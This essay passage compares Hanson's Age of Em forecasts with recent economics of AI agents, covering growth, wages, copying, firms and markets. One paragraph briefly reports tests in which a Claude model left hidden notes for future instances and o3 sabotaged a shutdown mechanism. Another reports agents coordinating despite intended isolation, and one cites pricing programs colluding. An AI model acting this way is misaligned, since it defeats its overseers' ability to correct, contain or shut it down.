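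Energy and raw materials may be harder to expand. Doubling every input in the 2001 model raises output by only 71 per cent, which partly allows for scarce land and ores. The time a machine shop takes to reproduce its machines includes no similar allowance. One reader of Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* calculated from the world's cement production, about two billion tons a year, that monthly doubling would let ems surround the sun with thin solar cells in about two years. The reader meant this as a serious possibility, but a sceptic could use the same calculation to argue that monthly doubling won't last that long.

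Caplan wrote on Econlib that he'd be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's growth rate, which would add three or four percentage points. In a second post, he argued that for the economy to double every month, people would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He called odds of one in a million generous for monthly doubling, even if ems arrive, and predicted that at least 95 per cent of economists who study growth empirically would agree.

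Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that somebody could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them, and his book describes the period after people overcome such obstacles again. The first city or country to remove them might quickly dominate the world, so governments have a strong reason to try. In a later summary, Hanson wrote that the growth rate has twice increased more than fiftyfold, each time in less than one doubling time at the old rate.

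This is a good answer to anyone who thinks obstacles must prevent any speedup in growth, but it is weaker support for the monthly figure. The economy now takes about fifteen years or more to double, so a decade-long transition would fit his historical pattern but last several times as long as the book's entire em era.

Caplan's estimate is hard to reconcile with Hanson's formula. If machines can do every job, growth at least doubles as long as computers get cheaper by more than about 1.3 per cent a year. Caplan can't resolve this by adjusting the model's numbers, so he rejects the model. He accuses Hanson of applying standard growth theory mechanically to a situation it was never designed for. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* expresses similar doubts about other forecasts of growth above 30 per cent a year, calling them useful thought experiments with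 limited methods. Growth at several times today's rate seems plausible to me only if computers can do nearly every job, and the theory gives no particular reason to choose one month.

### AI agents in recent growth theory

Economists have since worked out what happens if AI can do all valuable work without using scanned brains. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any job and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts or academic economics.

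Restrepo shows that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. If only people did some of this work, the rest of the economy would expand until that work became the most valuable to automate. People may always do some supplementary work, because the computing power needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

People still earn wages in this economy, but the cost of replacing them with computing limits their pay. Suppose a unit of computing produces £1 of output. If replacing an hour of a therapist's work takes 30 units and an hour of a translator's takes one, the therapist can earn at most £30 an hour and the translator £1. Restrepo's result shows that having a comparative advantage in something, meaning work at which they are least bad relative to machines, guarantees people something useful to do but not pay that keeps up with the economy. This addresses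 the common objection to Hanson that people will always have such an advantage.

Restrepo agrees with Hanson that wages depend on the cost of using a machine instead of the worker, that growth no longer requires more people, and that labour's share of income falls towards zero. But he expects average wages to end up higher than before AI, while Hanson expects them to collapse unless people pay extra for human service. They differ because in Restrepo's model an extra unit of computing always adds the same amount to output, so a worker who saves 30 units stays worth £30. In Hanson's model, computers keep getting cheaper to make, so the worker's value falls too.

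Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers will gain even in Restrepo's model. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but workers today start from partial automation, and the remaining automation could leave them worse off. They also point out that scarce materials such as rare earths could limit growth even if AI could do every job.

Restrepo finds that output eventually grows as fast as computing, but he doesn't forecast how fast that will be. He reports that the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, which is 29 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.7 years. If output grew at that pace, growth would be closer to Hanson's 2001 estimate than to a monthly doubling. Even 29 per cent may be too high, because computers also need energy and machinery to do physical work, and Restrepo counts these as part of computing where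 they matter.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach similar conclusions by asking whether capital complements labour or replaces it. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when owners accumulate hammers today, the return on them falls and wages rise. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that US capital is not a close substitute for labour. If robots can use the hammers, the number of human hands is no longer a limit. Factories can then in effect reproduce themselves, and capital's share of income, which has ranged from 20 to 40 per cent in rich countries, rises towards 100 per cent.

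Trammell and Patel's ownership figures also bear on Hanson's hope that humans will live comfortably on their investments. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and about 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. For many others the main asset is a house, which Trammell and Patel consider an especially poor way to profit from automation. Humans as a group could grow rich while a large minority had neither wages nor investments. Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the argument combines several separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out. Hanson's 2001 model ignores wear, which matters for chips because firms replace them every few years.

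### What current evidence can test

The copying argument is about the price of a finished job, and the price of a token can be a poor guide to it. If tokens become ten times cheaper but an agent uses five times as many per job, the price of the job only halves. Failed attempts also add to the cost. Google DeepMind's AI attempted about forty Erdős problems for every one it solved. If the few hundred dollars per problem was the price of each attempt, each solution cost roughly $10,000.

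The cost of training a language model to a fixed level of ability has fallen fast. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms did as much for language models between 2014 and 2023 as a 22,000-fold increase in training computing would have, and that more efficient hardware contributed another factor of 45. Together, these gains made the same performance about a million times cheaper to train, or four to five times cheaper each year. This supports Hanson's assumption that machine labour gets cheaper quickly, although it measures the cost of training a model, not running one.

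Hardware alone has a less encouraging record. The price of a given level of performance from ordinary microprocessors fell by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013. The chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same physical limits. If algorithms also stopped improving, Hanson's formula would give growth closer to the 14 per cent in the table than to the 45 per cent. Most of the acceleration in his long-run forecast depends on these trends.

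A chip shortage is mostly relevant to the transition. The token shortage Epoch AI reported fits the case of the 24,000 computers, in which hardware owners collect most of the gain. High prices during such a shortage don't refute the claim that pay falls to running cost. They would begin to count against it if they lasted for years after chips and electricity became plentiful and many companies were selling equally good agents.

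The size of the shortage depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world's computers equal between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The capacity estimate is from 2023, but even a thousand times that capacity would equal at most a hundred million brains. Current AI agents may need much less computing than a brain for some jobs and more for others. If the figures are even roughly right, hardware could limit the replacement of human workers for a long time after the software is good enough.

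Employment figures for young workers in jobs exposed to AI are also mainly evidence about the transition. Firms can stop filling junior posts before they dismiss anyone, so young workers would probably feel the effect first. But in the lawyers' market, all the humans kept their jobs with 600 computers and none did with 24,000, although a copy cost £2 an hour to run in both cases. High interest rates or too much hiring a few years earlier could also reduce the number of junior jobs. A closer test would compare pay for tasks agents do well with pay for similar tasks they do badly.

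People can keep jobs that a machine could do well enough if the machine costs more. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that human workers would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The copying rule implies the same result as long as running a machine costs more than paying a person. A laboratory demonstration therefore gives little indication of when wages will fall.

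Total output shows no sign of the second stage yet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that computing became enormously cheaper while long-run US growth stayed near 2 per cent. Unless other sources of growth weakened at the same time, this is a problem for the first stage of Hanson's model, in which cheaper computers contribute about 1.4 percentage points of annual growth. This record doesn't test the second stage, because those computers helped workers but could not replace them in most jobs.

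## Deriving firms and social life among copies

Cheap copying would change how people organise work as well as what they earn. Hanson first concludes that an employer can afford to train an em far more thoroughly than any firm trains a human, because one round of training serves every copy. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview he gave while writing the book, he imagined producing a billion good lawyers this way. The inference depends only on costs, so it holds for any worker whose skill survives copying, whatever the worker feels about the job.

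The same argument applies to AI agents, but an economy of them could run on far fewer originals. An em who is an excellent lawyer may be a poor plumber, so an em economy needs originals for many kinds of work. A language model does many kinds of work after one main round of training, so its developer can spread the cost of training over jobs as well as copies.

In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He expects it to make specialised versions of its models, which would differ in their skills but share most of their factual knowledge because facts take up so little storage. Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

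### When every copy makes the same mistake

The cost argument leaves out the risk that workers copied from a few originals can all make the same mistake. Suppose a thousand lawyers each draft one contract, and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting a clause wrong. If their mistakes are independent, about ten contracts will be faulty, and almost never more than twenty-five. If the lawyers are copies who all read the clause the same way, there is a 99 per cent chance that every contract is sound and a 1 per cent chance that all thousand are faulty. The average is ten in both cases, but an insurer would treat them as very different risks.

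Checking also works less well when the reviewers are copies, because they can share mistakes. If three independent reviewers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If the three always err together, the second and third add nothing. If half of each reviewer's mistakes are ones that every copy makes, the majority is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring that below 5 per cent.

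Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that copying one agent within and between firms could produce mistakes that don't cancel out across the economy. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, make the stronger claim that trading programs triggered the crash. On either account, the crash is a reason to worry about fast automated traders failing together. But the programs weren't copies of a single model, so the crash is weak evidence about how often copies would fail together.

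Copies of a model don't behave exactly alike, since their wording is usually partly random and different documents lead them to different answers. Ems would also diverge as they gained different experience. An advantage of a shared mistake is that a developer who finds it can correct it in every copy at once.

Caplan raised a related doubt about innovation. Hanson expects em progress to consist mostly of many small improvements that workers make on the job, and Caplan asked why that would continue when the innovators all descend from a few people. Patel expects a huge population of AIs to have more ideas, as larger human populations did in the past, but the people in those populations differed from one another. If a million copies mostly think of the same improvement, a firm will get far fewer ideas from them than from a million people.

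### Copies that last a few hours

An em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for the whole day. A copy that works eight hours and then ends needs it for only eight hours, so each hour of work costs a third as much. Hanson told io9 that this saving is large enough to make most em workers short-lived. In *Book Review*, Alexander describes a surgeon whose employer keeps reloading the same rested version of her, so one night's sleep is enough for any number of operations.

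The employer loses whatever the spur learned and didn't write down. If hardware costs £2 an hour, as it did for the contract lawyers, an em who carries on from day to day costs £6 per hour worked and a spur costs £2. Paying the extra £4 is worthwhile only if what the continuing em remembers from an hour's work is later worth more than that. This may be rare for a surgeon who sees new patients every day, but common for a lawyer in the middle of a long case.

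Hanson's alternative to ending a spur is to retire it at a much slower speed, but this saves less than it seems to. Running costs rise in proportion to speed, so an hour of experience costs the same at any speed. A spur retired at a thousandth of human speed experiences about 8.8 hours a year and uses as much hardware as 8.8 hours at human speed, which is more than it used in its whole eight-hour working life.

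The spur forecast depends on both costs and psychology. Using spurs saves money because human brains need rest, but employers get that saving only if ems agree to end. Hanson thinks an em would see the choice less as dying than as deciding not to remember an afternoon. Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, argues that the choice could cause a great deal of conflict, since each spur would be fully aware and have its own identity. Alexander answers, in line with Hanson's reasoning about selection, that some ems will agree and employers will copy those.

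Firms already use something that looks like a spur. An AI agent with a large job can start several sub-agents, give each a piece of the work, and collect their reports before they end. Firms don't ask for the sub-agents' consent or pay for their retirement. They also don't get Hanson's two-thirds saving, because an AI agent doesn't sleep and costs almost nothing while it waits. They use sub-agents because several can work at the same time, and each can start with only the material it needs instead of the record of the whole job. A bad written brief does more damage to a sub-agent's work than to a spur's, because a sub-agent often has only that brief, while a spur starts with everything its original knew.

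An employer that doesn't need its workers' consent may still meet resistance. Hadfield and Koh mention 2025 tests in which one of Anthropic's Claude models, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for its future instances, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Such tests don't show how often AI models would resist in ordinary work.

### Teams that arrive complete

Hanson expects that employers will usually copy whole teams, partly because it costs less. People who have worked together for years know one another's habits, and a copied team keeps that knowledge, while a new group has to build it up. Ems would also want their friends with them. Hanson notes that friends are easier to copy than places. In a passage that Caplan quotes, he explains that a copied team can't bring its own small park and must either share the original with other copies of itself or move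 to a virtual one that may look the same.

Patel makes the same forecast for AIs. A group as effective as the early staff of SpaceX could be copied to work on a thousand projects at once. If the group were made up of AI agents, the firm would copy their roles, instructions, tools and notes. The cost argument still applies in this case, but the part about friendship does not.

One engineer has already directed about fifty agent workflows to port Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Porting is well suited to this because the old program shows what the new one should do, and automatic tests can compare the two. A team that has to decide what its customers want has no finished program to test its work against.

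Whoever arranges a mixed team of people and agents must also decide who checks whose work. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong (2025) in which each member can either correct errors or introduce new ones. The best order depends on the chance that a member corrects an existing error divided by the chance that they spoil correct work. Members with higher ratios should go later.

Suppose 30 per cent of drafts contain an error. An agent corrects 80 per cent of the faulty drafts it sees and spoils 8 per cent of the sound ones, a ratio of 10. A person corrects only 60 per cent but spoils 2 per cent, a ratio of 30. If the person checks last, 6.4 per cent of drafts end up wrong, compared with 9.6 per cent if the agent does. The person should therefore check last, despite catching fewer errors, because their ratio is higher. If the agent spoiled few enough sound drafts, it should go last instead.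 A second copy of the agent would probably do worse than these figures imply, because it would tend to miss the same errors as the first.

### Clans that answer for their members

The copies of one person form a clan with a shared reputation, because a client cheated by one copy will expect the same from the others. Suppose a copy could gain £10,000 by cheating and normally earns 2p an hour above her running costs, or £40 over 2,000 hours of work. By herself, she has little to lose. But if her clan has a million working members, each earning the same margin, it loses £20,000 for every hour that clients stay away. The clan therefore has a strong reason to police her. It can also attract employers by accepting liability for any damage she does.

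This argument rests mainly on costs and game theory, but it works only if members care about their clan, or at least fear it, and somebody has money to pay the damages. Hanson told io9 that ems could trust their clans more than other groups, and that clans could coach members using the experience of millions of similar copies.

A developer is a little like a clan, since one copy's bad behaviour can hurt sales of all the others. The agents themselves own nothing a court could take. Hadfield and Koh discuss two possible remedies. The law could require every agent to have a registered person or company that answers for all its actions. But courts rarely hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users are giving agents ever broader instructions. Alternatively, the law could treat an agent as a legal person, like a company, and require it to hold assets a court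 could seize. A clan would combine the two, because it would answer for its members and have assets.

Either remedy depends on knowing which agent did what. An em would have trouble hiding its clan, since it thinks and remembers like its original. AI agents can disguise themselves much more easily. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, warn that one operator can appear as many, and that someone banned from a platform can open another account. They discuss safeguards such as digital identity documents and iris scans that prove an account belongs to a unique human.

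In August 2026, METR reported that a large group of AI agents had coordinated with one another although their developer meant to keep them isolated. This fits Hanson's expectation that copies would cooperate easily, but it also gives reason to doubt that cooperation leads to discipline. Clan members have a reason to stop a cheat because the harm falls on their clan. If the harm falls on someone else, similar agents may just as easily help the cheat.

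Cooperation isn't automatic either. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to betray the other but both do better if neither does. The models failed to coordinate in a game where both players wanted to but each preferred a different way of doing it. A clan would face this second problem whenever it had to decide which member got the better job.

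### Faster managers and larger firms

A manager with a forty-hour week can supervise forty people if each needs an hour of her time. An em manager who runs ten times faster than her staff has 400 hours in the same week. A company of 10,000 workers needs four layers of managers if each manager supervises ten people, but only two if each supervises a hundred. With fewer layers, less information gets lost on the way up. Hanson infers that em firms would be larger and better coordinated. He adds that clans could own part of the firms where their members work, which would better align the interests of workers and owners.

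Speed wouldn't make management cheaper, because a manager who thinks ten times faster needs ten times as much hardware, but one mind would know what ten managers would otherwise know between them. This advantage is smaller in conversation, where a slow employee's one-minute answer feels like ten minutes to the boss. Hanson expects most ems to run at about the speed of the people they deal with. The argument about attention rests on costs, while the argument about ownership requires workers who can own shares and care what the shares are worth.

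In the Bun project, a human manager directed software that works much faster than people do. Patel instead imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers, review every change to its software and answer every customer. A central version then absorbs what the copies have learned. He suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one role.

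Patel differs most from Hanson in letting copies merge their memories, since Hanson's ems can split but can't recombine. If merging worked, a firm could end a copy after an hour and still keep its experience, and the £4 calculation for spurs would no longer matter. Today, agents' experience is mostly passed on through written notes or by developers training a new model on records of past work.

Patel claims that such a company would have no conflict between its employees' aims and its own, though he concedes that shareholders would find it harder to control managers who know everything. Hadfield and Koh's doubt about what an agent is really pursuing seems the stronger point, because if the AI Pichai has a slightly wrong aim, the 30,000 managers copied from it will have it too.

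### Whether firms grow or shrink

Economists usually explain a firm's size by comparing the cost of doing something inside it with the cost of buying it from outside, an idea that goes back to Ronald Coase in 1937. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents can find suppliers, compare quotes, negotiate and monitor contracts at very low cost, so firms will change what they make and what they buy. In the 1987 example, halving the cost of coordination led the company to buy its part for £100 instead of making it for £102.50.

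Patel changes a different number by asking why anyone would pay another firm's markup for a skill that can be copied. If the company can copy the supplier's skill and also produce the part for £90, making it costs £92.50 in total and the company stops buying. The outcome depends on whether anyone can buy the skill or it comes from data that only the supplier has. Patel expects such data to become a firm's main protection against competitors, which would leave many suppliers in business.

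Hadfield and Koh note that several traditional limits on firm size, such as slow communication and workers' dislike of work, come from human nature and may not apply to AI agents. In one model they discuss, as the cost of keeping different skills in one firm gradually falls, the economy suddenly switches from many specialised firms to a few very large ones. They add that large firms don't always have market power. Patel doesn't think one firm must take over everything, because a company's internal plans can drift away from what customers want unless profits and losses correct them. Hanson's forecast of larger firms has some support from theories that don't assume scanned brains, but predictions of firm size are no more certain for AI agents than they were for computers in 1987.

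### Markets in which agents deal with agents

In Hanson's world, ems are the customers as well as the workers. Shahidi and colleagues consider a nearer future in which humans remain the customers and send software agents to shop, look for jobs and bargain for them. They expect these agents to be cheap for much the same reason that Hanson expects low em wages. The best human estate agents can charge high fees because they are scarce, but anyone can run another copy of the best software. Fees for software agents could still rise with the value of a deal if more computing produces better results.

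Cheap agents can also interfere with one another. If every applicant's agent sends a tailored letter to a thousand employers, the employers have more to read and learn less from each letter. Shahidi and colleagues are cautious about how much prices will converge, because many economists once predicted that the internet would remove price differences between sellers, and it largely didn't. That failed prediction is a useful warning to anyone applying standard theory to a new technology, because it relied on about the same theory they are using now.

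Tomašev and colleagues are mainly concerned with speed. They expect a large agent economy to emerge unplanned and to be openly connected to the human economy, so a crash could spread from one to the other before people could react. They also worry that people with better agents will get better deals, and that constant high-speed negotiation will widen the gap. They propose partial barriers, including separate currencies for agents. Hanson doesn't design such protections, and told io9 that he assumes light regulation because it is easier to analyse. But his retired humans would face the same danger, because ems running a thousand times faster would have eleven months to trade while an investor slept for eight hours.

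Competition between agents may also be weaker than Hanson assumes. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. A developer that sold the same agent to rival firms could help them keep prices high without the firms agreeing to it. If suppliers of labour colluded this way, pay wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of hardware.

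Another model they cite, by Ely and Szentes (2023), is a more pessimistic version of Hanson's argument about selection. Machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If some machines multiply faster than others and nobody can reliably tell them apart, the fast multipliers take over and human consumption falls to zero. Hanson also expects the most willing copiers to become dominant, but he expects human investors to share in the growth and stay rich, which they can do only if the copiers keep paying them.

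### Why fast minds live close together

Hanson expects em cities to be much larger than ours because virtual meetings cause no traffic, but signal delays would still keep colleagues close together. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which feels like a second to an em running at a thousand times human speed. An answer from 100 kilometres away therefore feels as if it takes a second, and colleagues who want that wait to feel shorter than a tenth of a second must stay within 10 kilometres of each other. At a million times human speed, they would have to stay within 10 metres.

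The forecast is based mostly on physics and costs, with a little psychology about how long a pause people will tolerate. Hanson's chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) adds that em cities would probably be toxic to ordinary humans, who would control most of the rest of the Earth.

Owners of present AI agents have much less reason to build cities. An agent often takes seconds or minutes to finish a step, so a delay of a tenth of a second from the other side of the world hardly matters, and companies can put data centres where they find power, cooling and land. The chips that run a single large model do need to be close together, but dense buildings are enough for that. Hanson's argument would apply if agents became much faster and their work depended on constant conversation.

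### Romance, religion and identity

In *Book Review*, Alexander illustrates Hanson's account of em romance with a copy of Elon Musk who meets a copy of Taylor Swift in a bar. The Musk copy looks up the odds and finds that Swifts accept invitations from Musks 87.35 per cent of the time. Each copy's clan advises it on the problems such couples usually have. Later, his job moves him to 10,000 times human speed, but her nightclub pays for only 100 times, so they can no longer have a normal conversation. She lets him run a faster copy of her when he is lonely.

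Two steps in the story would work for any copied worker. Records of earlier copies help predict the next one, and a large difference in speed makes conversation difficult. The other steps depend on the human wish for a partner, which ems would inherit from the people scanned. A language model's love letters aren't good evidence that it gets lonely, because developers can train it to write them.

The use of AI agents closest to social life among copies is searching for partners on behalf of humans. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which AI "clones" of people search an unlimited population of other clones. When people care about many qualities, small errors in how the clones represent people add up, and a person does better by meeting just two candidates face to face than by relying on the clones' search.

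Hanson expects many ems to be religious, because many people are. According to Reason, he thinks Christians would have to decide whether "copies share sins", and whether an em sins by splitting off a spur who foreseeably does wrong. AI agents are not known to hold religious beliefs or feel guilt, but the question of who is responsible for a copy's actions still applies to them, and a court can settle it without a doctrine of sin.

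Hanson proposed in a 2014 chapter that ems would think of themselves less as individuals with particular talents and more as members of a team. A passage that Caplan quotes adds that copies who carry out a plan they made before splitting would tend to feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagree would feel like different people. Clans might therefore discourage open disagreement. These predictions assume that the copies remember being one person before they split. An AI agent has no such memory, and it isn't obvious whether "the agent" is the trained model, one running copy of it, or the role that a company has given it. A court may have to decide which of these can be registered or sued, but nobody knows whether any of them regards itself as someone.
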